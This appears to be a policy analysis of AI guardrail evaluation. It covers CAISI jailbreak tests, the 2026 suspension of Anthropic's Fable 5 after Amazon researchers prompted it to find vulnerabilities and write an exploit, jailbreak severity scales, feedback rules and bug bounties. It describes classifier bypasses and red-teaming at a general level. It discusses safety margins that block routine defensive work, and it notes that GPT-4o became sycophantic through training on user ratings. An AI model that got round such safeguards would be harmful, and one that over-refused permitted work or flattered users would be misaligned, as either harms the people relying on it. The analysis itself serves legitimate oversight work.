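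CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model, is more careful. It uses a private set of 30 requests for help with cyber attacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose. CAISI gave each model these requests directly, and then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Other AI models graded the replies for compliance. CAISI separately scored how much relevant detail each reply contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful.

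GLM-5.2 did fairly well on this test, refusing most requests with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in its answers. It complied with sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models. That benchmark measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counts against a model as much as a correct one.

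CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which an agent works through up to 300 messages to build an exploit, and the model never refused. Unlike the 30 requests, these tasks didn't state a malicious intent, and a real attacker has no reason to state one. But a company testing its own software could give an agent the same tasks, so a model that refused all of them would also fail legitimate defenders. The result shows that GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on wording, but it doesn't settle when a model should refuse.

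The sample is small for a test that could influence policy. If a model complied with 3 of 30 requests, its true compliance rate on similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model can also make the model look weaker than it is, because the chosen jailbreak may have scored highest partly by chance. But an attacker could switch jailbreaks whenever the first one failed, so CAISI's method of using one per model can make the model look stronger than it is. In its hijacking tests, CAISI avoided the first error by choosing the best attack on one set of examples and scoring it on another.

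The biggest difference between the two groups, as CAISI acknowledges, is that it tested the American models with the classifiers that the public gets and the Chinese models without any. It did so because people who run a model themselves would have no classifiers. The comparison is therefore between products as people would use them and can't show which country's developers are better at refusal training. CAISI also calls its results a lower bound on how easily GLM-5.2 could be misused, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

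Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, which argues for American action against China's AI developers, goes further than these results. It counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025 and calls the models' guardrails "consistently weak", noting that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. "Consistently" seems too strong, because GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even when CAISI used a jailbreak. The phrase fits better as a description of any open-weight model's guardrails against someone willing to modify the weights, but that includes American open-weight models.

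The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that the model's guardrails didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The assessment doesn't compare these guardrails with those of American models, because the testers had switched off the American models' classifiers to measure capability. The finding is still worrying, because in one of ten attempts Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

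### If every guardrail can be broken

UK AISI's record suggests that no current system would meet the criterion "has no universal jailbreak", and OpenAI itself considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built on deep learning. If so, the criterion can't help an official choose between systems, and a government that adopted it would have to block every release or ignore its own rule.

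The usual reply is that guardrails should be measured by the effort and time it takes to break them. A safe with a TL-30 rating has held out for 30 minutes against an expert with tools, and the rating is meaningful even though the expert would eventually have got in. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak also distinguishes between AI systems. In UK AISI's tests, the worst systems lasted minutes and the best lasted most of a working day.

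But seven hours of work wouldn't deter a criminal group that expected to steal millions, because it would pay an expert to do it, and an automated search might not need an expert. A jailbreak can also work on every copy of a chatbot, whereas opening one safe doesn't open the others of the same model.

The hours testers need to find a jailbreak may understate the protection. An attacker searching for a jailbreak has to send his failed attempts to the developer, which can close his account. If each attempt carried a 1% chance of losing the account, and he needed 300 attempts, he would have about a 5% chance of finishing on one account. He could open more, but each takes time and perhaps a stolen identity. Testers whose accounts the developer has agreed not to close don't face this obstacle, so their hours won't include the time an attacker would spend replacing closed accounts.

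The value of delaying attackers also depends on what defenders do with the time. UK AISI argues that the cost of building a model with any given capability falls quickly, so versions without good guardrails will eventually appear. Strong guardrails on the leading models can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a capability before most attackers can use it. Defenders can use this period to fix software, prepare public services or change the law. For cyber attacks, the buffer can't last much longer than the four to seven months that open-weight models recently took to catch up with the leading models. Guardrails that last six months may be very valuable to a bank, but only if it patches its systems in that time.

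The objection therefore rules out a pass-or-fail criterion but not a graded one, though the benefits of a graded one are more modest than the word "guardrail" suggests. A workable criterion would specify the harm, the attacker and the effort. For example, a government could require that a team of three specialists, with ordinary customer access and a stated computing budget, fail to find within 100 hours a universal jailbreak for biological weapons that preserves more than half of the model's capability. No government is known to have set such a threshold.

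The number of hours chosen would be partly arbitrary and would go out of date. Testers get better and attack tools get cheaper, so 100 hours in 2027 might be a harder test than 100 hours in 2026. Evaluators could correct for this by having each new team attack an older model as well. If testers now jailbreak last year's model in two hours instead of seven, a new model that takes them seven hours is a real improvement.

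## How serious a guardrail failure must be: the Fable 5 suspension

On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed an export control on two Anthropic models because researchers had bypassed the guardrails of one of them. UK AISI has bypassed the guardrails of every system it has tested, so officials need a way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. In June they had no agreed method, and US officials and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same report.

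### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the stronger guardrails. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on guardrails in the month before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had also told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection.

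Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening to share its report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June come from unnamed people on both sides. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter putting the models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost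 access.

The control covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

An export control was a strange tool for this problem, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one and Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries. Speed may explain the choice. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials reportedly saw the control as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and Fable would return to general release.

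Anthropic called the suspension a misunderstanding at the time, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, but it still trained a new safety classifier to block what Amazon had found. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The less guarded product therefore came back first, to users the government had approved. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations.

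### Whose evidence it is

The Commerce Department is not known to have published any technical findings about the bypass. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that the talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board. When the controls ended, he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" fits poorly with the administration's own executive order, which disclaimed any preclearance requirement ten days before the suspension.

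Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the problem was small. It mainly argues that less capable models could have done the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable 5.

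Outsiders broadly agree with Anthropic on this point. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* described the capabilities in the report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a coalition of cybersecurity experts also argued that weaker models had the same issue. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. Her opinion is worth more than Anthropic's own, though she wasn't a neutral choice of reader, since Anthropic gave her the report.

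These are expert judgements, and none of these people is known to have published a repeat of Anthropic's tests. Some important details of those tests are also missing. Finding a flaw is much easier for a model that has been pointed to the right piece of code than for one that searches a large program unaided. If Anthropic's staff gave the weaker models more direction than Amazon gave Fable 5, the models could differ in ability despite equal results.

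Several other claims rest on Anthropic's account alone:

- The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.
- In the few cases that get through, the answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.
- The technique didn't expose any cyber capability unique to Mythos-class models.
- CAISI tested both the old and the new guardrails and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

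The CAISI claim is the most surprising, because it implies that the government's own testers thought highly of the guardrails whose failure had led the government to act. But "extraordinarily strong" is a qualitative judgment, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how many hours CAISI's staff spent, what they tried, or whether they tested the original guardrails before the release or only after the suspension.

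Some independent evidence came in July from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers. It estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. This is good evidence that Fable 5 was better guarded than some of its rivals by the end of July. But FAR.AI tested it after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the result can't show how good the guardrails were on 12 June.

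The government may have had evidence of its own. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a second-hand summary of press reports, cites a White House official who said the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA. If the NSA did review them, its conclusions could considerably change how serious the guardrail failure appears.

### What counts as an acceptable failure

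Anthropic considers a guardrail failure tolerable if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't easily get elsewhere. This is a sensible way to think about harm, since a criminal who could have used Haiku 4.5 gains nothing from tricking Fable 5 into writing the same code. But the reasoning holds only if Amazon's report showed roughly the limit of what the technique could do. If the same prompts would also have uncovered flaws that no other model could find, comparing Fable 5 with weaker models would understate the danger.

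It also makes the acceptable level of failure depend on competitors. If one company releases a capable model with poor guardrails, every other company can correctly say that a similar failure of its own would add little to what attackers already have. If they all relax their guardrails for this reason, attackers end up with several easy sources instead of one, and blocking any single source accomplishes less.

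The government's position has to be pieced together from the remarks of unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the same bypass would have been acceptable in a weaker model, but any bypass, however small, was worrying when the guardrails protected an unusually dangerous capability. Fable 5's guardrails were the main thing keeping the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, and within three days of release someone outside Anthropic had got past one of them.

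That argument treats a minor bypass as a warning of worse ones. How strong is the warning? Suppose that an official thinks there is a 10% chance that Fable 5's guardrails have a serious hole. Suppose also that skilled testers would find a minor bypass in every badly guarded model and in 90% of well-guarded ones. When the official learns that testers have found a minor bypass, the chance of a serious hole should rise only to

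0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 11%

The numbers are invented, but minor bypasses are common in well-guarded systems, so we learn little from finding one. A better test would have been to use Amazon's technique to request things that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no such capability therefore matters more than its claim about Haiku 4.5, and officials should have wanted to check it first.

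The government's case was stronger on Friday evening than it looks in hindsight. Officials had a report from a company with serious security expertise, several other worried callers, and a developer that disputed the danger. Pausing for a few days to find out how far the technique went would have been reasonable. An 18-day suspension is harder to justify on the same grounds, because comparing Fable 5 with weaker models shouldn't take nearly that long. The control also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, although the guardrails Amazon's researchers had bypassed were Fable 5's.

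Officials also objected to how Anthropic had reacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This suggests a different criterion, under which a developer may have guardrail failures but must treat each one as serious until someone shows it isn't. That rule has some merit, but it would be harmful if any outsider with a minor bypass could force a developer to take a product offline, and some of those outsiders will be competitors.

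The official who had contrasted Mythos with other models added that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, to make sure the government's national security systems were hardened enough. A developer couldn't meet that condition by improving its guardrails, because the condition depends on how well prepared the government is.

Anthropic's own rules partly support the government's position. The company later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes writing exploits, and Amazon's researchers had gotten the model to write one. If the same rule applied in June, the guardrail failed at something it was designed to do, even if the exploit was trivial. Anthropic mostly judges the failure by what the attacker gained, while officials seem to have judged it by whether the guardrail worked. Both standards are defensible, but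 developers need to know beforehand which one they have to meet.

Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of these controls but said on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

### The safety margin and its price

Many cybersecurity requests are useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts them into four categories, and sets Fable 5's classifiers to treat each one differently:

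| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit writing, break-in tests, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find too | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
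| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The middle two categories are very hard for a classifier to tell apart. A programmer who asks the model to look for security flaws in some code may not know whether the code contains an easy flaw, a very obscure one or none. The classifier has to classify the request without that information, and without knowing whether the programmer owns the code.

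Anthropic builds in a safety margin by setting the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. The classifiers may then still catch a harmful request that is mildly disguised. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also affects how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it gets the user only something in the margin, and narrow and harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous behavior. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious kind. Anthropic classifies Amazon's technique as minor and calls it a borderline case.

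A more cautious developer will have more guardrail failures to report. If its classifier blocks some ordinary debugging, anyone who tricks the model into doing that debugging has technically bypassed a guardrail. A competitor that never blocked debugging can't have this kind of failure. A government that counted bypasses without grading their seriousness would therefore encourage developers to reduce their safety margins.

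A wide margin hinders people doing legitimate work. CyberScoop reported that some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work. Anthropic conceded that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* noted that, after the model's return, users reported more restrictions on coding tasks and even on basic biology questions.

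Anthropic published how often the classifier blocks the technique, but not how many more harmless requests it blocks. The second figure could easily matter more. Suppose users send a million coding requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a wider margin catches four more of the malicious ones while blocking another 0.5% of the harmless ones. That is about 5,000 extra mistaken blocks, or 1,250 for each additional malicious request caught. That number might be well worth accepting if each of the four requests would have led to an attack on a hospital, but far too high if Haiku 4.5 could have given the same help.

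The mistaken blocks inconvenience users less than plain refusals would, because Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8 to answer. This works well for someone debugging a website. It is an odd defence against Amazon's technique, though, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities. A user who repeats Amazon's prompts may get much the same help from the older model unless its own guardrails stop the request.

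If Anthropic was right that the bypass was harmless, the new classifier probably added little security and caused some inconvenience for ordinary programmers. Anthropic was wrong about the bypass if the classifier closed a dangerous hole. Either way, Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to add the classifier, which helped get its product back. A government that wants fixes to improve security should ask for the false-positive rate before and after each fix, and for evidence that the blocked behavior was dangerous.

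The figure of over 99% also covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report. It doesn't show how well the classifier would work if an attacker changed the prompts.

### Four criteria for severity

Anthropic blamed the confusion partly on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. On 30 June it announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered a fuller draft on 3 July.

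The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the same technique works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

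Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled a user must be at handling AI models. A jailbreak that only a very skilled prompter can carry out might still yield answers that a professional hacker would value.

The scores add up to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair is possible.

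Amazon's technique would score very unevenly:

| Criterion | Likely score | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero or close to it, if weaker models really could do the same | Whether Anthropic's comparison was fair, and whether the technique could reach further |
| Breadth | Low to middling: several vulnerabilities, but one published kind of task and one exploit | Whether the technique works on harder kinds of attack |
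| Ease of weaponization | Fairly high for finding flaws, because the prompts resembled ordinary questions | How much work remained between a flaw and a usable attack |
| Discoverability | High if many users would think of the same questions, low if Amazon kept an unusual technique confidential | How unusual the technique was |

On Anthropic's evidence, the first row alone determines the rating, and the bypass is CJS-0. An official who didn't accept that evidence would have to consider the other rows, and the simplicity Anthropic cited in its own defence would then make the jailbreak look worse.

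The draft would still have been useful on 12 June, because it would have directed both sides to a single measurement that they could have made together over a weekend. But it does not specify what to compare the model with, and that choice can determine the result. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbroken model that finds it today scores zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

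A harder question is whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts as a tool the attacker already has. The draft counts comparable resources that are publicly deployed. Anyone with $300 could apparently have jailbroken Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, so everything those models can do once jailbroken was arguably already available. If so, weak guardrails at one company would lower the severity scores for jailbreaks of all other companies' models. Assessors could avoid this by comparing the jailbroken model only with what other models do when used normally, but that would overstate what an attacker gains.

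It also matters who judges the severity of a failure. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and set the timetable for repairs alone. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models will be tempted to score them low, while a rival or a researcher who wants credit will be tempted to score them high. CAISI would be a natural choice to assess American models if it had the money and published its reasoning.

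### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a severity framework in November 2026. According to Business Standard, the framework's four factors are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

The Forum's criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. The biggest change is to breadth, which in Anthropic's draft measured how many targets or kinds of attack a technique works on, so a jailbreak that worked on a single vulnerability scored zero. The Forum's "capability scope" covers how broad or how powerful the unlocked capability is, so a jailbreak that does one devastating thing could score well above zero. Under Anthropic's draft, assessors would have had to use their discretion to raise the final level. The Forum also uses "deployment"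 in place of "weaponization", a milder word for much the same idea.

The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, so officials can't use it to rate the severity of a jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen. That severity might depend more on whether the model's answers are correct than on how many people know the jailbreak method.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened the framework to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had already compared Anthropic's proposal to CVSS. A shared scale would similarly help a developer with 50 reported jailbreaks decide where to start. But a software flaw has a base score that doesn't change when attackers get better tools, whereas a score based on capability gain will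 fall as other models improve. A jailbreak may also work on only some attempts, so two assessors could test the same one and disagree about whether it works.

Neither list of factors directly covers what the jailbroken model is connected to. Microsoft, as cited by Business Standard, advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorized access, rather than by the technique alone. The same jailbreak is likely to do far more damage in an agent with access to a company's customer records than in a chatbot that can only reply with text.

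No government is known to have adopted the Forum's framework. Adopting it now would be early, since the Forum is still testing it on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026. The framework's score ranks jailbreaks by severity, but a government would still have to settle the main question from June, which is what score justifies asking for a repair and what score justifies shutting a model down. It could reasonably reserve suspension for jailbreaks that give expert attackers something new and that the developer can't fix quickly. Amazon's technique, as Anthropic describes it, would meet neither condition.

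### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published four commitments to the government on the day the controls ended. Some continue work it was already doing:

1. Access before release. When a model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, designated government partners will get expanded early access to the model and to its guardrails. They can run their own capability evaluations and test the guardrails before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
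2. Information about failures. Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the relevant officials, and share its new guardrails so that others can test them. It will also give the government its threat intelligence reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Executive Order 14409 set up.
3. Joint research. Anthropic will create teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and provide computing power and expertise in attacking models.
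4. A common standard. It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and contribute tests and tools.

Access to the guardrails is the most valuable of these for a guardrail evaluation. CAISI often receives models with guardrails reduced or removed, and it can't use those to test what the public version would refuse. With both versions, officials could have looked for something like Amazon's technique before 9 June and agreed with Anthropic on how much it mattered before there was a product to take offline.

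The wording gives Anthropic a lot of discretion. It doesn't specify how early "early access" is or how soon Anthropic will notify officials, and the company itself will apparently judge whether a model advances the frontier enough to qualify. Anthropic also doesn't promise to delay a release if government testers find a serious jailbreak. There is no known penalty for breaking the commitments, but Anthropic has good reason to keep them after losing its best product for 18 days.

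Anthropic also called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. Equal treatment would matter in practice because the two models that FAR.AI broke for under $300 each come from companies that made no such promises on 30 June.

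## Human feedback in training and from users

Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to a new classifier in under three weeks, but Amazon had influence that most people who find a fault in a chatbot lack. It is a major investor in Anthropic and had called senior officials.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, and it refuses because her question resembles one from someone planning an overdose. She complains to the developer. A full feedback loop then has five steps:

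1. Report: the complaint reaches the developer with enough detail to reproduce the problem.
2. Triage: someone decides how serious it is and how soon to deal with it.
3. Diagnosis: engineers work out whether the model or a classifier refused, and why.
4. Repair: they retrain the model, adjust the classifier, or change the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model gets with every conversation).
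5. Check: they ask the pharmacist's question again in several wordings, and make sure that the chatbot still responds safely to a suicidal user.

A complaint form collects feedback but doesn't ensure that the developer acts on it. A pharmacist might report that a chatbot refuses her question, get an automatic thank-you message, and find that the chatbot still refuses it a year later. A government that asks only whether a feedback channel exists would rate this developer as highly as one that fixed the problem in a week.

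Chatbots often also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the developer can train the model directly on these ratings. This uses far more ratings than a team could read, but it skips triage and diagnosis, so the model changes without anyone having worked out what users liked or disliked.

### How ratings change a model

The model that developers train to predict raters' choices is called a reward model. It gives every answer a score r that fits those choices:

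P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either. If answer A scores two points higher, they choose it about 88% of the time.

The developer trains the main model on several signals of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the trained model's behavior.

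A government tester usually sees only the finished model, which reflects all of these signals. If the model flatters people, the tester can measure the flattery but can't tell whether it came from the raters' instructions, the thumbs-up data or something else. To find out, the tester would need the instructions, a sample of the ratings, the weights, and probably a second version of the model trained without the suspect signal. Few developers would volunteer all that, and training the second version could be expensive.

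China's regulators have the most explicit powers to inspect this process. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company under inspection to explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in CSET's translation, also requires data labellers to pass an assessment before starting work. Nobody may review their own labels, and a reviewer must approve every label used for safety training. An assessor then checks at least ten sets of work records. The standard's definition of labelling probably covers rating a model's answers.

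These rules can establish that the raters were qualified and supervised, but not how their ratings changed the model. They also seem to be written for staff and contractors, so an ordinary user's thumbs-up could be used in training without anyone checking it. A company that wants to train on what users type must offer them a convenient way to opt out, for example within four clicks of the main screen.

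### Complaint rules in China

China's binding Interim Measures also cover how chatbot providers handle user complaints. Article 15 requires providers to set up an easy way to complain, publish their procedure and time limits, deal with complaints promptly and tell people the outcome. Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by a method such as further training, and report to the authorities. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law specifies the penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

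The Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) would have given providers three months to prevent a model from generating the same forbidden content again, through retraining or a similar method. The final text has no such deadline and doesn't mention preventing a repeat.

The draft would have been easier to enforce, because an official could have waited three months and tried the same prompt again. But a model can express the same forbidden idea in many ways, so a provider that had to prevent every repetition might have blocked the whole subject. The final version is easier for providers to comply with, but it gives officials no way to test whether a repair worked.

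The duty to correct the model applies only to illegal content. Article 15 would entitle the pharmacist to a reply, but Article 14 wouldn't require the provider to stop the chatbot from refusing her question.

GB/T 45654-2025 lets assessors check whether providers meet their duty to handle complaints. Each provider sets its own time limit for handling them. The assessor tests whether the complaint channel works and compares the provider's records with that limit, and the provider must satisfy every point to count as compliant. This gives providers an incentive to set long limits, because a company that promises two days and once takes three could fail, while one that allows itself 60 days and always meets the deadline passes. Regulators could avoid this by setting one maximum for all providers or by publishing each provider's typical handling time.

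The standard's rules on monitoring staff come closer to diagnosis and repair. The provider must have enough of these staff for the size of the service, and their duties include collecting and analysing complaints. The assessor interviews them and looks for records showing that their work led to better answers. The provider should also deal promptly with safety problems it finds while the service is running, using methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model learns from scores on its own answers).

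Under the standard's 2024 predecessor, which AGORA reproduces, a company submits its safety assessment when it files a service with the authorities. If the service is new, these checks have hardly any complaints to draw on. The complaint records become useful when the provider reassesses its model after an important update, but the standard leaves that assessment to the provider and doesn't define "important". Neither the standard nor the Interim Measures requires anyone to publish the records.

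### The American purchasing rule

The US government also has a written feedback requirement, but only for language models that it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The memorandum, M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

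A seller must provide at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to send feedback. "A general inbox" is enough for feedback, and it only has to accept complaints about answers that violate the two principles. The seller wouldn't need a channel for reporting other serious guardrail failures, such as a jailbreak an agency employee found that made the model write working malware.

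The agencies also had to give their own staff a process for reporting answers that break the principles by 11 March 2026. New contracts must allow the agency to end the deal if the seller refuses to correct a violation, a threat that probably encourages repairs more than the inbox does. But the memorandum sets no deadline for a reply or a repair, and doesn't require anyone to check that a repair worked.

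A complaint may not reach anyone who can fix the model. Agencies often buy models through resellers, who may be unable to retrain them, or as part of a larger software product. Vought acknowledges that any changes to the product then depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

M-26-04 is a purchasing rule that binds agencies directly and sellers only through their contracts. It doesn't require any government test before a model's public release, and a developer that sells nothing to federal agencies can ignore it. It also excludes the development of general-purpose tests and standards for AI, which is the kind of work CAISI does. National security systems are exempt, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

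An agency may ask for more than the minimum, including what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, which kinds of output its filters restrict, and how it tests for bias. An agency could use these requests to learn how a developer uses ratings, but they are optional and must concern the two principles.

Lawfare criticised the memorandum for letting sellers evaluate their own performance and for giving existing contracts a "free pass". The first criticism seems right, since most of the required evidence comes from the seller. The second is a little too strong. Under the memorandum, agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend one. However, "where practicable" makes it easy for agencies to do nothing until then.

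### Bug bounties and jailbreak reports

Jailbreak researchers can usually tell a developer much more than ordinary users can. A good report from a researcher includes the exact prompts and how often they work, which speeds up triage and diagnosis. Developers voluntarily set up special channels for these reports.

Some feedback channels pay people for their reports. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of a new version of its classifiers, then being tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company ran the program through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) raised the maximum to $35,000 and made the program permanent.

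The permanent program covers biological threats. Researchers accepted through an application process receive a set of harmful questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic pays them for universal jailbreaks, basing the amount on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It also checks whether its monitoring detects the attacks, so a single submission can test both the classifiers and the monitoring.

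Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even the jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Keeping the techniques secret makes sense because a prompt that no longer works on Claude might still work on another company's model. But the agreement also covers everything else about the program except its existence and the researcher's own participation, so a researcher whose report sat unread for two months couldn't say so publicly without permission. Anthropic could publish the number of reports and the average time it takes to fix a jailbreak without revealing any technique.

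A government could learn a lot from those numbers. If a hundred skilled people spent a year trying to win $35,000 and none succeeded, the jailbreak is probably hard to find, but the same result from three people would be very weak evidence.

Anthropic opened another HackerOne program in July 2026 for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. On 30 June, it said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to cripple a power grid, as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Its draft severity scale is meant to help with triage.

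All of this should speed up the first two steps, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to a repair date. The promised immediate countermeasures start only after the company has decided how severe the jailbreak is. If a researcher and Anthropic disagree about the severity, as officials and Anthropic did in June, the repair could take weeks even if the round-the-clock team reads the report within minutes.

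### When users' ratings made a model worse

In April 2025, feedback helped make GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, noticeably worse. Bug bounties and complaint rules, by contrast, are based on the assumption that feedback improves a model.

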